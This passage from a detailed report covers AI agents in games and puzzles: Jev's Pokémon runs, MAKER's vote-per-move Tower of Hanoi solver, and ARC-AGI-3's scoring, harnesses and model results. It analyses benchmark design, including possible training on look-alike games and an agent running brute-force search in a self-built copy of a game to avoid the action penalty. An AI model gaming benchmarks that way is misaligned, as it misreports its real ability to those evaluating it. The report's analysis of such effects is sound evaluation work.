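The 20% is a best case, and it measures the benefit of inheriting tools and notes from earlier play. The match with the expert's harness is more impressive, because it suggests that a strong model can now do much of what Joel Zhang and the challenge's organisers did by hand, such as deciding that battles need their own agent. An engineer still has to supply the cycle of revision and define the kinds of things the model may store. The expert's harness also came from the same thesis, so the strength of the comparison depends on how good that harness was, and all five configurations used the same model.

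The decline of the frozen harnesses has at least two possible explanations. Skills that suit the first routes may not suit later puzzles, so the model would have to keep learning. Or the stored notes may contain errors that do little harm until the game depends on them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by freezing the harness after a person has corrected its notes.

### World of Warcraft without the screen

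In the most recent case of help with perception, the model received no images at all. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026), published on 3 October 2026, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cleared the starting zone for orc characters in the online game World of Warcraft in 40 minutes without dying. The run used an open-source project called agent-wow, and Astra exchanged messages directly with the game server instead of pressing keys.

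The developer gave Astra one task, to create an orc and complete every quest in the zone. He says he provided no ready-made tools for moving or fighting, so Astra wrote its own. According to *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* (2026), a Russian news report, it built a module that interpreted dozens of types of server message and a Python script that turned the messages into a description of the current situation. For navigation, it wrote a C++ program around an existing route-finding library. Astra had less help with its tools than Gemini did in 2025, when an engineer designed every part of the harness.

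Astra had far more help from its data. The run used a private server with open-source software, and Astra could read that software's database, which lists the quests, the characters who give them and where creatures appear. It also had the server's navigation data. A human player has to learn these things by exploring or reading a guide. "Blind" is therefore a misleading description, since Astra lacked only the picture and had exact information about much that the picture would not have shown.

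In *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 克雷西 (2026) is most impressed by Astra's planning. Before the final cave, Astra went to a trainer to learn new abilities, and it took on two quests there so that it could do both in one trip. The prompt suggested neither step, and 克雷西 concludes that Astra worked them out from the quest data and the positions of the characters. Astra may instead have remembered the usual order from guides to this 2004 game. Changing the quests in the private server's database would help show which explanation is right.

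Astra also walked through walls in a few places where the navigation data wrongly marked a route as open. The published accounts contain no evidence that Astra detected the error. A player looking at the screen would at least have seen a wall, but an agent that works from a program's internal data will treat a mistake in that data as a fact about the world.

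## Programs that run the process and leave the model small choices

In September 2026 a model called Jev finished Pokémon Red, although it could not decide for itself what to build or where to go, as Astra did in World of Warcraft. Jev comes from TypeSafe AI, a company that former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida founded with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. Kumari explains in *What is Jev?* (2026) that Jev is a decision model, which receives a question and the permitted answers from a developer's program and returns one of those answers with a probability. It is not a language model, produces no text, and did not see the game's screen. Apart from these choices, the process manager did nearly everything that a player does.

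### Two projects with Jev

Andrew Boyd, whose company sells a platform for building agents, announced his Pokémon Red run on 17 September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*. Jev beat the champion six days later. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that the harness gave Jev a list of options with some facts about them, and Jev picked one. Claude Opus 5 watched the game log, and when Jev got stuck, it changed the options, their wording or the facts. Viewers sent tips in a chat, and the useful ones went into the options too.

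The harness changelog had 474 entries, most of which described a logged failure and the change made in response. If they all date from those six days, a person or program changed the harness about every 18 minutes on average. Jev had crossed one ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes, and it had walked into the closed entrance of the room of Lorelei, a member of the Elite Four, 53 times.

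Loops like these are to be expected when a model chooses from a list. If the list looks the same as it did a moment ago, the model will probably make the same choice, so whoever writes the list has to break the loop. The shut entrance is partly the harness's failure too, since a list limited to actions that could work would have left it out. Another change made Jev decide every six seconds instead of about once a second, so a loop uses fewer model calls per minute but doesn't end.

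Boyd's run therefore had the two strongest kinds of help, a menu of options and changes during play. It resembles Continual Harness, except that a much stronger model revised the harness for a weaker one. It may be better evidence of Opus 5's ability to diagnose failures from a log than of Jev's ability to play. Tom's Hardware contrasts the run with chatbots that had stalled for months and mentions that Claude Opus 4.5 still hadn't finished the game in January, but GPT-5 had finished it by then.

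Christian Mathiesen, of the company Frigade, built the other harness. His program read the game's memory, found routes with A* (a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a known map) and listed the legal options. Jev then picked from the list. The program never wrote to the game's memory, so it could not cheat by moving the character or adding items. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and "never left Pallet Town", the town where the game begins.

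The same model made no progress without the menu, and that failure is the best available evidence of what the program contributed. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen has the game's Professor Oak say that Jev only knew where to go next because it had a guide. The line advertises Frigade's product, which guides people through software, but it also describes the run fairly. Mathiesen estimates the cost at $1 to $1.70 per 24 hours, whereas Hu's run with Claude Fable 5 cost about $11 an hour. Much of that gap exists because Mathiesen's harness left the model so little to do.

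*Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti*, a later Tom's Hardware article, reports at least two successful attempts to beat the game with Jev. It doesn't name them, but the second is probably Mathiesen's. The article is mainly about a developer known as stmonty, who took nearly the opposite approach. He trained a very small model to predict the effect of button presses from the screen, then had it search for a sequence of 14 presses that would pick a starting Pokémon. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with none for random presses, although pressing A repeatedly would also have worked. He suspects that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the plan. His model had to learn what the buttons do, and it got as far as the first few seconds of the game.

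Neither Jev project reports how well random choices from the same menus would have done. If most options eventually led somewhere useful, a random player might also have finished, only more slowly. The 474 changes to Boyd's harness fixed problems that Jev had already met, so running the final version again from the start, without changing it, would show whether it is reliable or needs Opus 5's help every time.

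### Tower of Hanoi

Nobody knows the best choice at every point in Pokémon, so we can't tell from the runs how often Jev chose well. In Tower of Hanoi, a program can check every move. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task.

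In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out the full list of moves without running code. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. The Apple researchers found that putting the solving procedure in the prompt hardly helped, and that the models began to reason less as the puzzles approached the point of failure, even though they had room to reason more. They saw this as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

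Critics replied that the sudden collapse could come from a small error rate compounding over many moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. Its success rate would fall sharply as disks were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

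The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as his co-author. Lawsen argued that models had stopped because the full list of moves would not fit within their output limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because at roughly ten tokens per move, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen later said that he had written the comment partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But he was right that some of Apple's larger River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat, had no solution, and that the Apple researchers had marked models as failing them.

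Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, models solved very large ones. But models still failed at Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. In another 2025 comment, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan objected that the test had banned tools, and that models which can run code can solve puzzles beyond the size at which they otherwise fail. That is true and useful, but it changes the question, much as o3-mini's MiniGrid program did, because the model makes one good decision, to write a ten-line solver, and the program then makes the million moves.

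Compounding errors explain only part of what Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. So the chance of a correct move depends heavily on the puzzle. The Apple researchers suspected that the model had seen many more examples of Tower of Hanoi in training.

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoided this complication because the models started with everything they needed. The models' failures in that experiment make it plausible that many of the Tower of Hanoi failures were also failures to carry out a known procedure. A program might reduce such failures by having the model carry out only a few steps at a time.

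### A vote on every move

Meyerson and colleagues, at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, took this remedy to its extreme with a system called MAKER, which used a new call to the model for each move in Tower of Hanoi. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

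1. The harness sends the model the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a solving procedure. The procedure says to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.
2. The model answers with one move and the position that results.
3. The harness discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
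4. It repeats the question until one answer has three more votes than any other. That move goes into the solution, and the resulting position goes into the next call.

The model never sees its earlier moves, so it can't show the effect that Sinha and colleagues found, where a history full of mistakes leads to more mistakes. It has to write the new position correctly, because the next call has no other record. The vote covers the move and the position together.

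To see what voting does, suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, that there is only one possible wrong answer, and that errors are independent. The votes then form a race that ends when one answer leads by k. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. Swapping every correct vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

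1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.99, p/(1 − p) is 99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. The table shows the effect over all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of error per move | Expected errors in the whole task | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0 |
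| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the average number of votes per move from about 3.1 to 4.1. With about a third more votes, a task that usually fails nearly always succeeds. For the same reason, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

MAKER did better than the 34% row because its model was more accurate than the one in this example. Meyerson and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At that rate, a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error.

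A poor model requires far more votes. If p is 0.6, a 95% chance of finishing without an error requires a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per move. At p = 0.5, voting has no effect, and below that it makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Voting also works best on very small pieces of a task. If one call returned 500 moves at 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of answers would be entirely correct, so the harness would need far more answers before enough of them agreed. This would cost roughly 150 times as much as voting on single moves, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. Coding systems that vote on whole programs work with much larger pieces, so they are less able to correct small mistakes.

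Meyerson and colleagues conclude that small models without a reasoning stage suffice for long tasks. In their tests, these models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate stayed steady as the number of disks grew. But the prompt contained the whole strategy, so the model only had to choose which disk could legally move. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the model has to find the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as a test of execution only.

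### Errors that repeat

The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail in other settings. If a model gets a question wrong for the same reason each time, asking it again only adds votes for the wrong answer.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence that errors don't recur on the same moves. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors. Even if each move the model got wrong in the first run had a 10% chance of going wrong again, about a third of such tests would show no repeated errors.

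The full run showed that errors did cluster. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong and found many more than would be expected if errors were independent, unless the harness discarded long and badly formatted answers. Long answers were less reliable because the model sometimes made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. Accuracy fell to around 90% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the clustering further, whereas trying to repair them kept answers that came from muddled reasoning.

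One move still needed 18 votes, which should practically never happen at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. In the published samples, both wrong answers came from reading one peg upside down. The model took the top disk to be number 14, when it was number 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. Both answers contained this illegal move but listed the resulting position differently, so the harness counted them as separate candidates, which split the votes for the same mistake. If the model had written the position the same way each time, the vote would have been closer, although later samples confirmed that the correct answer was pulling ahead of each wrong answer.

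In a worse case, described in *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (2026), the blogger backnotprop gave Jev a straight and told it the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush, the stronger hand. Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had in all five runs. MAKER's rule would have accepted this answer after three votes. The blogger chose this single hand to make a point, but it shows that a model can be consistently wrong even when it has all the relevant facts. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes, or using different models, so that one misreading is less likely to repeat.

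### A known task and a known state

MAKER works only if errors are independent, someone knows how to split the task into small steps, and each call receives everything that matters about the current state. Tower of Hanoi fully meets the last two conditions because a two-part rule solves it and three lists of numbers describe its state.

The key-and-door game from the beginning of this report meets neither condition. At the fork, the agent doesn't know whether the key lies north or east, and voting can't reveal it. Voting could stop the agent from misreading a wall or miscounting its position. It would also waste votes when two moves are equally good, because reaching a lead of three between evenly matched answers takes nine votes on average. In Cinnabar Mansion, Claude's problem was a false record of what the switches did. Every voter would have received that record, and most would probably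 have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

The two Jev projects met these conditions by using the game's memory and a programmer's knowledge of the game. A program can always read the character's location from memory, and a menu of options splits up the task. Jev did not always choose correctly, but Pokémon lets players recover from mistakes. After losing to the champion's Alakazam, Jev had to beat the Elite Four again, but it won later that day. By contrast, a single wrong move would have made MAKER's solution imperfect.

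Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt at having the model split the task itself. Their system multiplied large numbers by repeatedly breaking the problem into two simpler ones, with votes on how to split it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a known method and no hidden information, so this only partly relaxes just one of the conditions.

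### Checkers outside the model

At the step that took 18 votes, both losing answers put a large disk on a small one. A few lines of code that check moves against the rules would have rejected them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had already argued for such checks with Valmeekam and other colleagues in 2024, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They held that language models are good at suggesting plans but can't guarantee that a plan works, so the guarantee has to come from outside the model.

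In their proposal, the model writes a complete plan and a set of critics examines it. Some critics are ordinary programs that check whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. Others may judge style, and these can be language models. A controller collects the objections and prompts the model for a new plan, repeating this until the plan passes every critic or the attempts run out. Any plan that passes is correct if the programs check the right things. Mathiesen's harness instead removes illegal actions before the model chooses.

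Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a standard block-stacking test, within 15 rounds of such feedback. It solved only about 10% when the meaningful names in the same problems were replaced. A checker can reject bad plans, but the model still has to produce a good one, and GPT-4 seems to have relied on familiar words to do so. GPT-4.1 had similar trouble with random names in the grid game by Park and colleagues.

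Later work strengthened the case for outside checks but weakened the claim that the models can't plan. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when a correct program checked them. Most of the gain remained when the program gave no detailed criticism and the model just tried again. These results are a reason to doubt critic models that miss the same errors as the acting model, like the copies of Claude and Gemini in the early Pokémon harnesses.

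The same three researchers then tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocks World problems without a checker. It solved 52.8% of the renamed version and 23.6% of a set of longer ordinary problems that took 20 to 40 steps. These results are two years old, and newer models would surely do better. A checker still helps most on the longer problems, because a 40-step plan can go wrong at any step and a program can find the first error immediately.

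For a game like Pokémon, the hard part is writing the checker. It could easily reject a step into a wall, but to reject a wasted trip it would need to include which errands unlock which areas, which is most of what a walkthrough contains. In Boyd's run, Opus 5 filled this role by judging from the log that something had gone wrong. Unlike a program with the rules built in, it could be wrong, and it acted only after Jev had failed.

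## ARC-AGI-3: grid games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short grid games in which the player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The player gets neither a full method, like the one in MAKER's prompt for Tower of Hanoi, nor menus designed by people who know the game, like the ones Jev chose from in Pokémon. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

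The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a board of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, which models receive as text. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between actions, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, so the memorised knowledge that helped models in Pokémon should help little here.

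The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how the harness will use its replies. The model has to work out for itself what counts as winning, and if it gets that wrong, good navigation won't help. The earlier grid studies didn't test this. In the key-and-door game, for example, the agent knew that it was looking for a key.

### One game, move by move

The board in the public game ls20 has a small block in a maze, a few marks on the floor, a symbol in the bottom-left corner and a coloured bar. A first attempt at the opening level might go like this.

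1. The player presses the first key. The block moves up and the bar gets shorter, so the key probably means "up" and the bar probably limits the number of moves.
2. The player tries the other keys, which move the block down, left and right. Walls stop it.
3. The player heads for a framed symbol that looks like an exit, but the block can't enter. The framed symbol has the same shape as the one in the corner, turned a different way.
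4. The player walks over a mark on the floor, and the symbol in the corner rotates.
5. The player now has a theory: the corner symbol is a key, the framed one is a lock, and the two have to match. It steps on the mark until they do.
6. The player returns to the frame, the block goes in, and the next level begins.

If the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. Later levels add marks that change the symbol's shape or colour, so the player has to combine what it learned earlier.

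The trip in step 3 brought the player no closer to the exit, but it gave the clue to how the level works. Step 4 is the hard part because the player has to connect a move in one place with a change somewhere else. In Cinnabar Mansion, Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly failed to make that kind of connection between switches and barriers.

Random moves win the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation allows some lucky wins on first levels, but its usual limit for random play is one win in 10,000 attempts. Of the 13 people who tried the game, six finished all seven levels.

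### How the score works

A search program can solve many levels of these games without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that kept a map of every board state it had reached and systematically explored the untried actions. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version, far more than the language-model agents of the time.

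The foundation therefore scores how few actions a player needs, compared with people. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent took. The level score is

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

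Suppose an agent finishes five levels of a six-level game.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.76 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 41.7%, although it completed 83% of the levels. The limit for five completed levels, 15/21 or 71.4%, doesn't affect this score. This calculation follows the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The equation in the technical report applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the surrounding text agrees with the methodology that the maximum is 115%.

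The harness stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so any finished level earns at least 4% of that level's credit. Very low totals mean an agent hardly ever gets past the tutorial. Finishing only the first of six levels at human pace earns 4.8% for that game, so an agent that did this in about one game in ten and finished no other levels would score 0.5% overall.

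### Which humans

The foundation paid members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game had at least two solvers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score over 90%, which can't be right for ordinary players. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on these games.

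The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when an even number of people did. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could decide a level. Since only people who complete a level are counted, the baselines for late levels come from the better players. In the game sp80, only two of 12 people finished, so the baseline for the last level is based on those two.

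A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that the designers chose a measure that guaranteed the result. The complaint is partly fair, because the first figure counts games that anybody solved, while the second is an efficiency score with a squared penalty. But a fairer comparison still showed a gap in March, since even 48% was far above what any model could do then.

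Human players were also not paid to save actions. They earned $5 for each game they finished, however many keys they pressed, and pressing a key to see what happens takes a person less effort than thinking it through. A model can reason at length before every action without lowering its score. A model that beats the human baseline has learned the game from fewer moves, but not necessarily with less thought.

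Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used by the foundation to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder and use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. The official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games, because anyone can prepare for them. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

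### From 0.5% to the ceiling in eight months

The table shows how leading models scored on the semi-private set with the foundation's own minimal harness, now called the Standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
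| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure comes from the revised report of April. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%. The foundation then changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. These changes can't fully explain the difference between the launch and revised scores, because they could only raise scores and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. With scores this low, the ranking means very little.

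ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus 5 beat five public games that no model had beaten. The foundation only had time to run it at high reasoning effort, so it might score above 30.16% at the maximum setting.

Later scores are at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100%. Since September, the foundation has also reported results from a second harness, in which Astra had already reached 99.9%, so the later scores shouldn't be read as a rise from Astra's 62.7%.

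Smaller models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. They scored 78.1% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, where the model infers a rule from worked examples without acting. The ability to infer a rule from supplied examples is evidently not enough for a model to find one by experiment.

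Training on similar tasks may account for some of the rise in the top scores. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. A laboratory could generate thousands of similar games, have a model play them, and train it on the successful attempts. The private games differ from the public ones partly to make this less effective. But the foundation's post on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, and outsiders can't check.

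### What each harness lets the model keep

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. The harnesses differ in which parts of its earlier work the model still has available when it chooses its next action.

In the Standard harness, the model gets no tools. It can see earlier boards, its actions and whatever it wrote in its visible replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two further features. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from the earlier boards, its actions and its short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so that limit holds at most 42 boards, but a human needs about 50 actions for the sixth level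 of one public game.

A model can get around both limits by copying everything important into each reply, and Astra was good at this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows notes that Astra wrote in a shorthand it invented. For one game, Astra recorded which cell to click to rotate or lengthen a part, followed by an ordered list of changes still to make. For another, it recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

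The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's programming interface. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form the foundation can't read, and it uses compaction instead of dropping the oldest part of the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and any developer can turn them on. Neither contains anything specific to the games, but both belong to OpenAI, and another company's equivalent may work better or worse.

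The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
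| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two headline scores are each the best in their column, but they come from different settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, presumably because a model that retains its conclusions doesn't have to derive them again. It still cost about $315 per game at maximum effort, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

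The bottom row suggests that compaction, or more broadly keeping the early part of the game, helped more than preserving private reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The odd result that "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness fits this too, because a model that can't reason privately may reason in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. This is an inference from one table, and running the model with each feature on separately would test it directly. OpenAI didn't publish such a breakdown for GPT-5.6 Sol either. With both features on, that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

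### Did the harness solve the games?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the same bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The article also corrects The Next Web's earlier comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores came from different harnesses, and with the same harness the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

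The headline is overstated, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got at least 96.7% on harder ones, so the features alone do not explain Astra's score. They also do far less than the harnesses in the Pokémon runs. They supply no map, route, critic or list of options, and Astra still had to work out the rules and the goal.

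OpenAI thinks the Standard harness withholds memory that its models have in ordinary use. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen alone but scored only 7.8% on small puzzle games, and it blames the harness for much of the confusion it saw. The human tests support this explanation more than the foundation acknowledges. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that people and models got identical information. Their instructions were identical, but the testers could remember their earlier thoughts, while the harness erased the models' thoughts after each action.

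The foundation has changed its position on harnesses. Its technical report said the official leaderboard would not use one, because a future general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific help from people. As evidence, it cited a test of harnesses that researchers had built around three public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The report takes this as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three, so by the report's own account the harness carried over to one and failed on the other.

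The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI's post in July, Chollet still ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided the results state them along with the cost, although he granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". The Decoder adds that Claude's interface may already have offered features that the foundation's setup for OpenAI's models lacked. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July came from the harness. OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 5, because it comes from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.16% comes from the harder semi-private ones.

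Since Astra, the foundation has published both kinds of score. It still thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", since the games are deterministic and each has a fixed goal. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. This is based on a Provider Adapter result, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

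The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to what an agent can do in actual use, because a company that deploys Astra will normally leave these features on. The Standard score measures a narrower skill, which is deciding what to write down when the model will have only its notes. That skill still matters for long jobs, because compaction also loses details.

### The Strands claim

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the Strands harness. The model's official score is 30.16%, and Strands Agents presents the gap as a sign of how much intelligence is wasted without a harness.

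The two scores come from different tests. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, whereas the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games. The post mentions no outside check and doesn't say how many attempts the result took. The foundation has a community leaderboard for custom harnesses, but developers report their own scores there, and nobody verifies them by default. Strands Agents has published its code, so others can try to repeat the run.

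Opus 5 also had much more to work with than in the official test.

1. A program wrote the current board to a text file and added it to a log of the whole game.
2. Opus 5 could search the log, and write and run its own scripts.
3. It wrote a list of actions to another file.
4. The program carried out the list, logged the results and called the model again.

The published code starts a new agent for each round, so it keeps the record of the game in files rather than in a growing conversation. Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that developers use in production. That may be true of the general toolkit, but the code also gives the model the format of the game's actions and takes its tools from PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers had helped the foundation test ARC-AGI-3 before launch. Under Chollet's rule, the code would not qualify for the official leaderboard.

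The model still did much of the work. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts, about 29 per game, and nothing in the post suggests that a person told it how any game worked. The foundation saw similar behaviour when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It used another script to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

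Access to code also changes what the score measures. Only actions in the real game count, so an agent that has worked out the rules can build a copy of the game, try thousands of moves in it and then play the shortest solution. The squared penalty was meant to discourage brute force, but it doesn't apply to a search outside the real game. The agent still has to discover the rules with real moves, so the score still rewards learning them in few moves.

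## Slay the Spire, NetHack and a hand-made text adventure

Slay the Spire and NetHack generate a new layout for every run, so a player can't finish either game by following a walkthrough. A walkthrough also can't help with the small text adventure that Derek James wrote to test AI agents, because he never published the game. Death is permanent in Slay the Spire and NetHack, whereas a Pokémon player who loses a battle can carry on.

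### Climbing the tower

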